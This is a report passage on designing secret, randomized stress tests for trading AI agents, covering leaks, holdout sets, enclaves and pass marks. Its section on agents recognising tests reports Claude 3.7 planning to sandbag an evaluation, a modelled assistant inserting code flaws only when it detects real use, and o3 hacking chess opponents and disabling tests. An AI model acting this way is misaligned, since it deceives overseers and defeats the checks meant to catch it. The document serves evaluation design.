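### Testing agents with unfamiliar partners

Researchers have the most experience with changing the other agents. DeepMind released Melting Pot, a collection of simulated games, for this purpose in 2021. Its first version had about 85 test scenarios, according to *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021). The second has more than 250 across more than 50 settings, according to *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022).

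Developers can train their agents in a setting for as long as they like, so the agents know its layout and rules, but in the test the agents meet background players they have never encountered. The tested agents are sometimes the majority and must keep cooperating despite a few strangers, and sometimes the minority and must adapt to the strangers' habits. In one scenario, four agents that prefer red berries join 12 players that all plant green ones. Berries ripen faster when most plants are the same colour, so the four do best by planting green too.

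Agapiou and colleagues trained agents with several standard methods, for a billion steps each. In three groups of games, including one about cooking together, the agents scored barely better than players that moved at random. In most other groups they beat random play but could still have done much better. The agents were small networks trained from scratch on games, and the researchers did not tune them carefully, so the results are better evidence of how hard it is to play with unfamiliar players than of how today's language-model agents would perform.

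To estimate the best possible score in each test scenario, the researchers also trained agents called "exploiters", each on a single scenario. In 16 scenarios the exploiter did no better than random play, though in five of these a different kind of exploiter did well. A supervisor could train exploiters on its own hidden scenarios. If an exploiter still fails a scenario after extensive training on it, the supervisor should find out whether any agent could pass before holding a failure against a developer.

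The Concordia contest applied the same idea to agents that negotiate in ordinary language. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. The contest drew 197 participants in late 2024, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. All the agents ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2, so teams competed only on the software they built around it.

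The agents faced five situations: haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, deciding whether to strike, forming an alliance between villages, and playing games on a reality show. For two months, teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the final agents on 14 held-out scenarios, which changed the time, the place, the number of players and the partners. They had told the teams how scoring worked but not whom their agents would meet.

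The average held-out score was 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible result to the best. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline that the organisers supplied. Scores tended to be 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or coordination.

Several participants said their agents had scored markedly higher on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have overfitted to the public scenarios. But the organisers also put uncooperative partners in some of the held-out scenarios, which may have made those scenarios harder. The language model was also weak, so the scores are limited evidence about stronger agents.

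The final round gives clearer evidence that partners matter. The five best agents and the baseline played against each other. The agent that had ranked first on the held-out scenarios came last by Elo rating, a measure that chess players use, and fourth of six by three other ranking methods. The winner had previously ranked fourth by Elo. A supervisor that tested the 12 developers' agents with only one set of partners could therefore get the order badly wrong.

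### The odds of meeting an unfamiliar family

Suppose a developer has tuned its agent to 30 of the 40 scenario families. The agent passes all of those and fails the other 10. If the supervisor draws 8 families at random, the chance that all of them come from the familiar 30 is:

(30 × 29 × … × 23) / (40 × 39 × … × 33) = 0.076

The draw therefore includes at least one unfamiliar family 92 per cent of the time, or 78 per cent with a draw of 5.

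Even so, if the pass mark is 6 families out of 8, the tuned agent passes 69 per cent of the time, because it can fail up to two unfamiliar families. A higher pass mark catches more tuned agents, but it also fails more agents that their developers prepared honestly. The table compares the tuned agent with a more robust one that would fail only 4 of the 40 families.

| Pass mark | Tuned agent passes | More robust agent passes |
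|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 69% | 98% |
| 7 of 8 | 34% | 83% |
| 8 of 8 | 8% | 39% |

Drawing more families doesn't solve the problem if the pass mark stays at three-quarters. With 16 families and a pass mark of 12, the tuned agent still passes 65 per cent of the time, because it can handle three-quarters of the pool. To fail this agent reliably, the supervisor has to require more than three-quarters.

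The supervisor can act on a weakness even if the agent passes the test overall. If an agent passes 6 families and fails 2, for example, the supervisor can require the developer to fix the two faults and then check the fixes with new scenarios from the same families. For families that involve irreversible harm, the supervisor could decide in advance that a single confirmed failure is enough to fail the whole test.

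A failed family also doesn't prove that the developer tuned to the others. The supervisor sees only the results, and even the more robust agent in the table has a 61 per cent chance of failing at least one family in a draw of 8.

The calculation changes if all 12 developers have hired the same consultant and know the same 30 families, because one draw then decides the result for everyone. There is a 69 per cent chance that they all pass and a 31 per cent chance that they all fail. The supervisor might take 12 passes as reassuring evidence about the market when it has learned about only one method of preparation.

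### Rotation, weights and surprise dates

The simplest alternative to a random draw is a fixed rotation, in which the supervisor divides the 40 families into five groups of 8 and uses one group a year, so that every family is tested once in five years. But developers who know the order can prepare for the next 8 and ignore the other 32. Keeping the order secret helps only for a while, because after four years developers can work out by elimination which families will be in the fifth test.

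A fresh random draw from all 40 families each year gives every family a one-in-five chance of being picked, whatever came up before. This preserves the broad incentive to prepare that Lazear describes, but each family has a 33 per cent chance of never being picked over five years, so about 13 of the 40 would go untested.

The supervisor can reduce the gaps by sorting the families into eight categories of five, such as payments, prices and suppliers, and drawing one family from each, so that every major category is tested each year. But if the tuned agent's 10 unfamiliar families make up exactly two categories, every draw will expose two failures, and with a pass mark of 6 out of 8 the agent will always pass. A supervisor that draws by category should therefore set a minimum standard for each category as well as for the whole test.

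It may also want to test the most dangerous families more often. But heavier odds for some families mean lighter odds for the rest, and developers may stop preparing for those. In the earlier example with a penalty of 100 and a preparation cost of 15, equal odds led the developer to prepare for all 40 families. If the supervisor instead picks 10 families as the most dangerous and always draws half the test from them, the expected penalties become:

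- 100 × 4 / 10 = 40 for each of the 10 dangerous families;
- 100 × 4 / 30 = 13.3 for each of the other 30.

The developer now ignores 30 families. If the supervisor draws only 3 from the dangerous group and 5 from the rest, the expected penalties are 30 and 16.7, and the developer again prepares for everything. Modest weights can direct attention to the worst dangers without neglecting the others, but the supervisor needs to know roughly what preparation costs.

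Even with these methods, a developer can submit an unusually cautious agent in the week of the test, so the supervisor also needs test dates that developers cannot predict. Nagaraj and Lee analyse a related problem, in which several monitors take turns checking a running agent. They compare four ways of spacing the same total number of checks. In the table, *N* is the number of monitors, each monitor makes one check per interval *Δ* on average, and *T* is the total monitoring period. The last column applies the formulas to four monitors that each check once a year.

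| Schedule | Longest time without a check | Four monitors, one check each a year |
|---|---|---|
| All together | *Δ* | 12 months |
| Evenly spaced | *Δ*/*N* | 3 months |
| Evenly spaced slots, random moment within each | At most 2*Δ*/*N* | At most 6 months |
| Completely random | Roughly (*Δ*/*N*) × ln(*NT*/*Δ*) | About 11 months over 10 years |

The economists Nagaraj and Lee prove that the average time needed to gather enough evidence of a lasting violation is the same under all four schedules. Each check contributes the same amount of information on average, so this time depends only on the number of checks per year. The schedules differ in the longest gap they allow between checks and in how easily an agent can predict them. Even spacing keeps the longest gap as short as possible, but an agent that knows the schedule can misbehave between checks. Random timing is unpredictable but occasionally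 leaves a very long gap. Nagaraj and Lee recommend the third schedule, which limits the gap and still hides the exact time of each check.

Under this plan, each agent developer would be tested once a quarter, on a random day. A small flaw is that a developer tested on January 1 knows it won't be tested again until April. An occasional extra test would remove that certainty.

The proof is about when monitors check, not which scenarios a supervisor should draw. Nagaraj and Lee also point out that spacing the checks differently cannot fix a blind spot that all the monitors share.

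### How a hidden pool wears out

Each round of testing leaves the supervisor with fewer secret scenarios. It may publish the scenarios afterwards so that others can examine the results, and even if it doesn't, developers may be able to see what happened from their agents' logs. If developers have seen full scenarios from 16 of the 40 families and the supervisor adds nothing new, on average 3.2 of the 8 families in the next random draw, or 40 per cent, will be familiar to them.

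The damage to the test grows slowly at first and then very quickly as more families are published. The last column below gives the chance that an agent passes 6 of 8 families if it handles every published family and fails all the others.

| Families already published | Average number in the next draw of 8 | Chance of passing on those alone |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 40 | 1.6 | Less than 0.1% |
| 16 of 40 | 3.2 | 3% |
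| 24 of 40 | 4.8 | 29% |
| 32 of 40 | 6.4 | 82% |

If a supervisor left the pool alone for several years, it would need to write dozens of new families at once by the time many developers were passing scenarios from published families. A supervisor that looked only at the first two rows might conclude that it could wait that long.

Replacing 8 families a year keeps the pool at 40, but it means writing the equivalent of a new pool every five years. The supervisor can save some of this work by keeping a family and changing the partners in it. The original Melting Pot paper similarly proposes that, as training methods improve, researchers can create more capable background players and build new test scenarios with them. An agent tuned to last year's rivals would then face a different problem in the same payment outage.

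Organisers of computerised exams face a similar problem. An adaptive exam chooses each question according to the candidate's earlier answers. Without a safeguard, the most informative questions would come up so often that candidates could pass them on to others. In a standard remedy, which Sympson and Hetter proposed in 1985, the computer asks the question it has selected only with a certain probability, and otherwise moves to the next best one. The organisers use simulations to set these probabilities so that no question reaches more than a chosen share of candidates, such as 20 per cent.

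The supervisor of the 12 developers might likewise want to reuse a family that separates strong agents from weak ones well. Even if families were drawn at random, about 2 of the 40 would appear in at least three of five annual tests. A limit of two appearances in five years would prevent this. But the supervisor can't control exposure as finely as an examiner can. Exam candidates work separately and can receive different questions, whereas all 12 agents share one simulation, so using a scenario once reveals it to every developer.

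### How feedback gives a hidden test away

Developers can also learn about a hidden test without seeing its scenarios if the supervisor lets them take it repeatedly and tells them their scores. Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrated this with a simple attack in *The Ladder*, a paper about machine-learning contests.

A developer can tune an agent to hidden scenarios using only the scores. For example, a hidden set might contain 100 scenarios, in each of which the right response is either to stop trading or to continue. The developer submits 101 agents that choose at random in each scenario and records their scores. Agents that score above 50 are right slightly more often than chance on these scenarios, and the developer reverses the choices of those that score below 50. A final agent that takes a majority vote of all 101 in each scenario will score about 79 on the hidden set and 50 on any other,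 because the scores gave the developer information about the test answers but not about markets.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it beats the developer's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise the developer sees its old score again. With a margin of 5 points, only a few of the 101 random agents would produce a new score, and the developer could not tell which of the others had done slightly better than chance. Blum and Hardt prove that the reported best score stays close to the true one even after many submissions, but the guarantee is weak for small tests. The possible error shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of test cases, so halving it takes about eight times as many cases.

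The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in a 2015 paper of that name, compares results on public and hidden data before revealing anything. If an agent scores 86 on the published scenarios and 84 on the hidden ones, the supervisor reports 86. The developer already knew that number, so it learns almost nothing about the hidden set. If the agent scores 90 and 72, the supervisor reports the hidden score with a little random noise added, perhaps 73. The supervisor also slightly varies how large a gap triggers this noisy answer, so that a developer cannot work out the hidden score by finding exactly where the answer changes. The supervisor can answer very many questions when the two scores agree, but only a limited number when they differ before it needs a new hidden set.

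Both methods suit a test with thousands of independent cases better than one with 40 scenario families, because variants within a family tend to produce similar results. Concordia's arrangement is safer for the agent developers. They can get frequent scores on public scenarios but are scored on the hidden ones only once.

### Variants that reward the same trick

A stress test can be easy to pass even if its scenarios are secret and freshly drawn from a large pool. The 4,800 payment outages differ in timing, length and extent, but if the best response to all of them is to stop trading, a developer can prepare an agent with that one rule, without knowing which outage will be drawn.

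The same trick may even work across families, because stopping is a sensible response to false prices, a duplicated message or a faulty clock. If stopping is enough to pass in 30 of the 40 families, an agent that stops at the first sign of anything unusual has the same 69 per cent chance of passing as the tuned agent, even if its developer has seen none of the scenarios.

Something like this happened in Melting Pot. In one of the cooking scenarios, a player that moved at random scored higher than any trained agent. The background players were good cooks, and the random player mostly stayed out of their way while the trained agents interfered. A supervisor could look for such scenarios by running a few simple agents through the pool before each test: one that always stops, one that always carries on, and one that acts at random. If any of them passes many families, the supervisor should change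 the scoring or the scenarios.

One change is to pair scenarios that look alike but require opposite responses. For example, prices might fall by 5 per cent in both scenarios. The agent should stop buying if the fall is due to false data, but keep buying if it is due to a large new supplier entering the market. To pass both, it has to find out why prices fell. The Fed's two market shocks can work in a similar way.

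Automatic filters may handle these pairs wrongly. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter discarded near-duplicates by comparing numerical summaries of each scenario's text. Such a filter could delete one of the two price falls, because their wording is nearly identical, and keep two outages that share a trick but are described very differently. Comparing agents' behaviour would be better. If dozens of varied agents always pass or fail two scenarios together, the second adds little to the first.

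More variants cannot make up for this. With the same correlation of 0.3 as in the earlier example of related variants, a formula that Nagaraj and Lee give for monitors with correlated errors puts the variance of the average over *n* variants, as a share of a single variant's variance, at:

0.3 + 0.7 / *n*

With 10 variants this is 37 per cent, and with 1,000 it is still 30 per cent, so the supervisor would do 100 times as much testing for a small gain in precision.

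To check how similar the generated scenarios are, the supervisor can train a simple agent, called an exploiter, on one payment outage and run it on a sample of the other 4,799. If the exploiter passes nearly all of them but fails when prices are false, the generator has produced many versions of one scenario. The supervisor can then keep a few of the outages and work on a family of scenarios that requires a different response.

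## Keeping scenarios secret before and during the test

Even a large and varied pool of scenarios gives little protection once developers have seen it. A scenario can leak through the people who write and check it, through whoever pays for the work, or through the computer it runs on, which may belong to the developer. Even without a leak, an agent may recognise that it is being tested.

### People who see the scenarios early

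Suppose 15 people, including authors, reviewers, programmers and contractors, can see the whole pool, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak that year is then 14 per cent. With 60 people, it is 45 per cent. The supervisor can limit the damage by showing each author only 5 of the 40 families, so that one author's leak exposes, on average, one of the 8 families drawn. A few people still have to see everything, because otherwise nobody could spot duplicates and gaps.

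Some of the best scenario authors may also work for developers. Cruz and Aji (2026) propose a sealed exam for language models in *LLM Olympiad*. They prefer to bar people who write tasks from entering models in the same round, and they would have separate groups set the rules, choose the tasks, run the test and write the report. A supervisor could similarly bar consultants who have developers as clients from writing scenarios, but few people may understand trading agents well enough to write good ones, and this rule would reduce that number further.

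People can leak test details without meaning to. Sculley and colleagues report that a few teams in a Kaggle contest on predicting earthquakes found and used a research paper that described the test data and included summary statistics and a graph. Supervisory staff could make the same mistake in a conference talk about how they design scenarios.

A benchmark's funder can get access to the problems through its contract, without a leak. Such access led to a dispute over FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research organisation that produced it, announced it in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. The contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and many of the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know about it. Epoch later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI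 had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the problems and solutions for all but a holdout set of 50. Epoch was still finalising that set and would give OpenAI the problems without the solutions.

The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material. An Epoch comment on the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* called the holdout set "unseen-by-OpenAI". The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that these statements were muddled. One Epoch official had suggested that the holdout set already existed, another had said Epoch was still working on it, and the final arrangement let OpenAI see the problems after all.

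Keeping only the solutions secret is a weak defence, since a company that has the problems can hire mathematicians to solve them. It would be even weaker in a stress test, because a developer that sees a scenario with false price data can probably work out the right response without seeing the scoring model.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, and a later result offers a limited check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in FrontierMath's hardest tier, along with their solutions, and Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems, five of them from the held-out 20. It solved 25 per cent of the held-out problems and 11 per cent of those OpenAI could see, the opposite of what tuning would produce. But the two groups may differ in difficulty, and the result could also be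 chance. If the model had been equally likely to solve any problem, at least five of the eight would have come from the held-out group about 18 per cent of the time.

OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a page on the version released in June 2026. If the 12 developers pay for the supervisor's test through a levy, the supervisor should make sure that paying gives them no access to the scenarios, and publish the terms before scenario writing begins.

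### The developer's own servers

When Epoch tested GPT-5 Pro on its 20 held-out problems, it had to send them to OpenAI. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep it on their own servers, and a tester sends each question through an application programming interface (API). Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that the company could in principle watch everything the tester does. They compare this with the Volkswagen case. Volkswagen needed software to detect a test because its customers had the cars, whereas an AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place and still controls the system, so it could switch to another version.

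ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI systems on puzzles that ordinary people can solve, deals with this by dividing its puzzles into three sets:

| Set | Who receives the puzzles | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Showing the format and helping developers prepare |
| Semi-private | Companies whose servers run the tested models | Ranking commercial models |
| Fully private | No outside company | Final scoring of ARC Prize's own competition |

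*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the semi-private and fully private sets in the second version of the test had 120 puzzles each. The third version consists of small interactive games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that its public games deliberately leave out some of the mechanics found in the private ones, to discourage developers from tuning to them. The public games are therefore a poor guide to what an agent will face, and a lower score on the private games is not by itself evidence of tuning, since the private games may be harder.

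The division lets ARC Prize test commercial models without risking a leak of its best-protected puzzles, but it also means those models are never tested on them. Even a private set becomes less useful with repeated use. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) estimates that four competitions disclosed about 10,000 scores from the same 100 hidden puzzles.

For the semi-private set, ARC Prize requires every company to sign a zero data retention agreement, a promise not to keep what the tester sends. Such agreements are cheap and quick, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that a tester could verify compliance. Sculley and colleagues add that the tester must trust the company not to change its policy later and everyone who handles the data not to make a mistake.

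Testers can also expose secret problems by mistake. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) describes a set of physics problems, about 50 of them private. The researchers generally used OpenAI's API because OpenAI trained its models on conversations from its chat website but not on API requests. Early in the project, though, they had entered some problems into the chat website, taking care never to enter the experts' solutions.

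An agent has more ways to leak a scenario than a model that only answers questions. It may send part of the scenario to a search engine, store it in its long-term memory, or pass it to another company's software. The agent's operator probably also keeps logs, which may end up in the next version's training data. A retention agreement would have to cover all of these companies and records.

Deleting the logs prevents developers from examining failures and fixing them. The supervisor could keep the only copy and let developers read the relevant parts after it has retired the scenario. Bucknall and colleagues note that outside evaluators depend on voluntary agreements and have little bargaining power. A supervisor with the right legal powers would be in a stronger position, because it could inspect a developer's systems and penalise the developer for keeping test data.

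### Testing every agent at once

Suppose the supervisor tests one of the 12 developers each week. The first developer learns that the test includes a payment outage, and the last may hear about it from a shared consultant before its own test in week twelve. Sculley and colleagues favour competitions partly because all entrants take the test at the same time, so each task is new to everyone.

Announcing a single test day, however, would encourage developers to run unusually cautious agents that day. The supervisor can avoid both problems by copying each agent on a different random day and running all the copies together at the end of the quarter.

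As with the Fed's new jump-off date, the supervisor should make the copies before it draws the scenarios, so that a later leak cannot help anyone tune the copies. Each copy has to include the agent's instructions, settings, tools and memory as well as its model, since a developer could otherwise add a rule for the payment outage without changing the model. But copies go out of date. If a developer fixes a serious fault the following week, the result will apply to an agent that nobody uses any more.

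Cruz and Aji combine these precautions in their sealed exam, which they model on the International Mathematical Olympiad:

1. The organisers publish a syllabus with the rules, the limits on computing and the method of scoring, but not the tasks or even the types of task.
2. Outsiders propose tasks. A small committee selects some and seals them.
3. Developers submit their models and may not change them afterwards.
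4. The organisers run every model with the same software and settings.
5. They publish the results, followed by the tasks and the scoring software.

Each team commits to one entry before the exam, so it cannot enter many versions and publish only the best score, as some companies did on Chatbot Arena. It can still try many versions on its own tests to choose its entry.

In the suggested timetable, the committee seals the tasks before a four-to-six-week call for submissions, so it has to keep them secret while developers can still change their models. The Konwinski Prize, a programming contest that Sculley and colleagues describe, reversed the order by freezing the entries for three months and then testing them on software problems that people had reported in the meantime. Those problems could not have leaked before the freeze. A supervisor cannot wait for a suitable market crash, but it can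 generate the details of each scenario after copying the agents. An earlier leak would then reveal at most the scenario families.

The sealed exam also depends on who runs the models. Organisers can freeze a model that a developer hands over, but if it stays on the developer's servers, they have only the developer's promise not to change it. Cruz and Aji would check for changes by asking some questions twice. A model that converts 3/4 to 75 per cent the first time and 0.75 per cent the second may have changed in between, or may just be unreliable. They acknowledge that their safeguards cannot detect a developer that secretly routes questions through another system, and they would rank handed-over models and developer-hosted models separately. A supervisor might likewise give less weight to results from agents it could not run itself.

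The two researchers have not tried the exam. They suggest a pilot with only 5 to 10 tasks, and they warn that with so few, the rankings could depend on which tasks the committee happened to choose. Publishing the tasks afterwards also means writing new ones every year.

### Hiding the test and the agent from each other

A supervisor could run the agents on its own computers, but developers may refuse to hand over models that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. A neutral third party could instead hold both the agents and the scenarios. Bucknall and colleagues consider this possible but politically difficult, because developers would have to give up some control to an organisation they trust.

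Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, replace most of that trust with hardware. They use a secure enclave, a protected environment on a computer chip that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. For a supervisor and a developer, the procedure would go like this:

1. One of them starts an enclave on a cloud provider's computer. That party can switch it off but has no other special powers.
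2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software running in the enclave. Both parties compare it with the fingerprint of the software they expect.
3. The developer uploads its model and the supervisor uploads its scenarios, both encrypted.
4. Each reviews the other's code, which may have secret parts blacked out. Software checks that the blacked-out parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
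5. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever they agreed should receive it. They then shut the enclave down.

Beforehand, the two can exchange mock versions of the model and the test to make sure that the real ones will work together.

An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used only GPT-2, a small, old model, and five test questions. In the new trial, Google ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model, on prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the secret AILuminate reserve. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, encrypted the prompts and judged the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own private prompts about harmful content.

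Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5 per cent. The main burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

The method still requires trust in several parties. The chip maker has to keep its secret keys safe, and users have to assume it will not conspire with the cloud provider. In this trial, Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model, so the evaluators relied partly on the company they wanted to hide their prompts from. A Google service also signed and verified the report that showed which software was running.

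Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, and adapting it would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore accepted that it could not inspect all of the code or confirm that it used only approved functions. Outsiders also could not rebuild every part of the system to check that its fingerprint matched. Most of the paper's authors work for Google or for OpenMined, which makes the software, but they report these weaknesses. A supervisor could remove the most obvious weakness by using a cloud provider with no stake in the agents.

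Trading agents would be harder to test this way. The trial used one model on one graphics chip, and Trask and colleagues say larger models will need groups of connected enclaves. The agents also need to reach search engines, payment systems and each other, but an enclave is secure only if it restricts outside connections. The supervisor would therefore have to simulate those services inside the enclave and erase the agents' memories afterwards.

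Perfect secrecy would also stop developers from helping evaluators. Bucknall and colleagues report that, after one outside audit, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. They suggest giving evaluators more information about the model instead, even if the evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows.

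### When the agent recognises the test

All these defences hide the scenario from the developer, but the agent still has to see it. Like Volkswagen's cars, an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test, even if its developer has never seen the scenario and does not want the agent to do this.

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that evaluators should plan for strategic behaviour unless they have compelling evidence that an AI system is incapable of it. In one example they describe, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 read that a high score in biology would prevent its release. It first planned to give some wrong answers, but gave the correct ones after reasoning that the situation was probably a test of its ethics. The evaluators recorded this as honest behaviour.

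As of mid-2025, Kovařík and colleagues described models' scores on tests of such awareness as "non-trivial but also not particularly impressive" and expected steady improvement. Much more capable models have appeared since, so today's agents would probably score higher.

An agent can behave differently in tests without understanding anything about them. In an experiment with simulated organisms, researchers tried to prevent fast reproduction by checking the rate during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly in those episodes and fast the rest of the time. Similarly, a developer that keeps whichever versions do well in a recognisable simulation may unintentionally end up with an agent that is careful only in that simulation.

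Kovařík and colleagues use a simple model to show that the value of tests depends heavily on whether the agent can recognise them. A company runs an AI coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it finds no deliberate security flaw, uses the assistant 10,000 times. The assistant may secretly prefer to write flawed code. If it wrote flawed code at a fixed rate of 1 per cent, the tests would almost certainly catch it. But a strategic assistant that always knows when it is being tested can write good code during the tests and flawed code afterwards, so the company learns nothing about its intentions from the tests.

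If an AI agent can never tell a test from real use, its best strategy is to write flawed code about once in 1,000 times. It then has a 37 per cent chance of passing all the tests, and if it passes, it will produce about 10 flaws in real use. Testing catches the agent most of the time and makes it behave better if it passes.

The result changes if real tasks sometimes contain proof that they are real. Suppose 5 per cent of real tasks contain such proof and no test does. The assistant's best strategy is then to write flawed code only when it sees the proof. It passes every test, whether there are 1,000 or 100,000 of them, and then produces about 500 flaws in real use.

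Kovařík and colleagues present the model as an illustration, and it assumes an AI system that skilfully pursues a hidden aim. They also mention the opposing views that developers will always manage to make tests realistic enough, and that very advanced systems will recognise any test as a test. They consider the evidence for the second view far from conclusive.

For the 12 developers' agents, the proof might be a confirmation from a real bank that the simulation cannot reproduce. Small flaws in the simulation can also reveal that it isn't real. Sculley and colleagues report that in a Kaggle contest on detecting signals from extraterrestrials, the organisers added artificial signals to real telescope recordings but had stored the two at different numerical precision. The tiny difference was enough to tell them apart. A generator that rounds prices differently from a real exchange would have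 the same flaw.

The supervisor can look for such clues by training a separate program to tell simulated trading records from real ones. If the program is right 90 per cent of the time, an agent could probably learn to do the same. Even if the program does no better than chance, a more capable agent might notice clues it missed.

Agents may also interfere with a test directly. Kovařík and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o3 model hacked its opponents in chess to avoid losing and "solved" a difficult coding task by disabling the tests instead of writing a working program.

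Both incidents were harmless, but an agent that could reach the supervisor's scoring model might read or change it. A secret scoring model therefore needs protection from the agents as well as their developers. The supervisor should run the model on a separate computer that the agents cannot reach, and record every message between agents to check whether they are discussing the market or the test.

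### Detecting a leak and responding to it

A leak may first show up as an unusually good result. If an agent passes 95 per cent of the variants in one secret family and about 70 per cent in similar families, the supervisor should investigate, though the developer may simply have prepared well for that kind of event. The gap between public and hidden scores will not reveal a leak, because a leak raises the hidden score and makes the gap smaller.

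Timing provides better evidence of whether an agent has learned a scenario. Suppose an agent cancels its orders two minutes before a simulated payment outage begins. The supervisor can rerun the same opening without the outage. If the agent cancels again, it has probably either learned the opening or reacted to something in the market that the supervisor overlooked. The supervisor can then rerun the opening with irrelevant details changed, such as company names. If the agent no longer cancels, it was probably relying on those details.

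The supervisor can also plant markers, such as a different invented name for the failing supplier in each author's and contractor's copy of a scenario. If one of those names turns up in a developer's training data or an agent's instructions, the supervisor knows that the scenario leaked and whose copy it came from. A marker will not reveal a leak if someone described the scenario in their own words.

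The supervisor should withdraw a scenario once it has good evidence of a leak, and withdraw the whole family of scenarios if the leak revealed how the family works. If it cannot find out which developers saw the scenario, it has to assume that all of them did. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a strict rule for a set of unsolved mathematics problems, under which Epoch AI removes a problem as soon as a person or an AI system solves it.

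The supervisor then has to rescore the test without the leaked family and choose a new pass mark. If the test had 8 families and a pass mark of 6, it now has 7 families. The table applies the two obvious choices of new pass mark to the agents from the earlier example, a tuned one that can handle 30 of the 40 families and a more robust one that can handle 36.

| Pass mark | Tuned agent passes | More robust agent passes |
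|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 (original) | 69% | 98% |
| 5 of 7 | 77% | 99% |
| 6 of 7 | 43% | 87% |

Either choice changes the difficulty of the test after the supervisor has seen the results. The supervisor would do better to draw two extra scenario families at the start and keep them sealed. If one of the 8 leaks, the supervisor can run a spare in its place without changing the pass mark.

All 12 agents should take the replacement, not only the one that seems to have benefited. Cruz and Aji set a similar rule for faults in the scoring software, under which the organisers disclose the fault, correct it and run every entry again. Retesting every agent is also important in a shared market because one agent's result depends on how the other 11 behave. The supervisor should therefore keep the frozen copies until it has settled any suspected leak. If it has deleted them, it can retest only the current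 versions, which their developers may have changed since learning what was in the test.

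## Keeping a secret or random test fair and open to challenge

A developer whose agent fails a secret or random test can complain that the draw was unlucky, that the supervisor rigged it, or that the test was wrong. These complaints need different remedies. Drawing more scenarios makes an unlucky result less likely but doesn't prevent rigging, and even a fair draw can pick badly written scenarios.

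### Bad luck in the draw

In the running example, the supervisor draws 8 of its 40 scenario families, and an agent has to pass 6. This pass mark of three-quarters corresponds to handling 30 families in the whole pool. An agent that handles 32 should therefore pass, and one that handles 24 should fail. A random draw often gets both wrong:

| Families drawn | Pass mark | Agent that handles 32 of 40 fails | Agent that handles 24 of 40 passes |
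|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 18% | 29% |
| 16 | 12 | 15% | 10% |
| 24 | 18 | 8% | 2% |

Drawing more scenarios quickly makes the weaker agent likely to fail, because it is far below the standard. It helps the stronger agent more slowly, because that agent is only just above the standard. Drawing 24 would also expose more than half the pool in a single round.

A cheaper remedy is to give a second draw of 8 to any agent that misses the pass mark by one family. The stronger agent would then fail only 6 per cent of the time, but the weaker one would pass 38 per cent of the time. The supervisor has to decide which mistake is worse, and may prefer to fail some good agents if the agents can do irreversible harm.

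Drawing one family from each of eight categories reduces the role of luck only if an agent's weaknesses are clustered. If the stronger agent has 8 weaknesses, one in each category, it fails 20 per cent of draws, slightly more than with a simple random draw. If all 8 are in two categories, it always passes, like the tuned agent in the earlier example.

The supervisor could also combine two years' results, as the Fed will do for banks, and require 12 passes out of 16. The weaker agent would then pass 14 per cent of the time, and the stronger one would fail 18 per cent of the time. A single draw of 16 would make both errors less common because it can't test the same weakness twice. Combining years also assumes that the agent stays much the same, but a developer may replace it several times in a year.

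Chance also affects the result after the draw, because many AI agents behave differently each time they run. An agent that handles a scenario 80 per cent of the time will fail a single run one time in five. If the supervisor runs the scenario five times and counts the majority result, the agent will fail only 6 per cent of the time. Cruz and Aji propose that organisers fix the number of runs and the method of combining the results in advance, so that nobody can rerun a scenario until they get the result they want.

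### One draw for everyone or one for each developer

If the supervisor draws a separate test for each developer, two developers with identical agents can get opposite results. For agents that handle 32 of the 40 families, the chance of this is 30 per cent. If all 12 developers had agents this good, about two would fail on average, and they could fairly say that their rivals had taken an easier test.

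A single draw for everyone avoids this complaint, because identical agents face the same families and, apart from variation between runs, get the same result. But agents with different weaknesses can still be lucky or unlucky, and if all 12 have the same 8 weaknesses, there is an 18 per cent chance that they all fail. The supervisor would then have to decide whether to restrict every agent in the market because of one draw.

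Separate draws would also use up almost the whole pool. Twelve independent draws of 8 would expose about 37 of the 40 families in one round, while a single draw exposes 8. A single draw is usually better for a population of agents that trade with each other.

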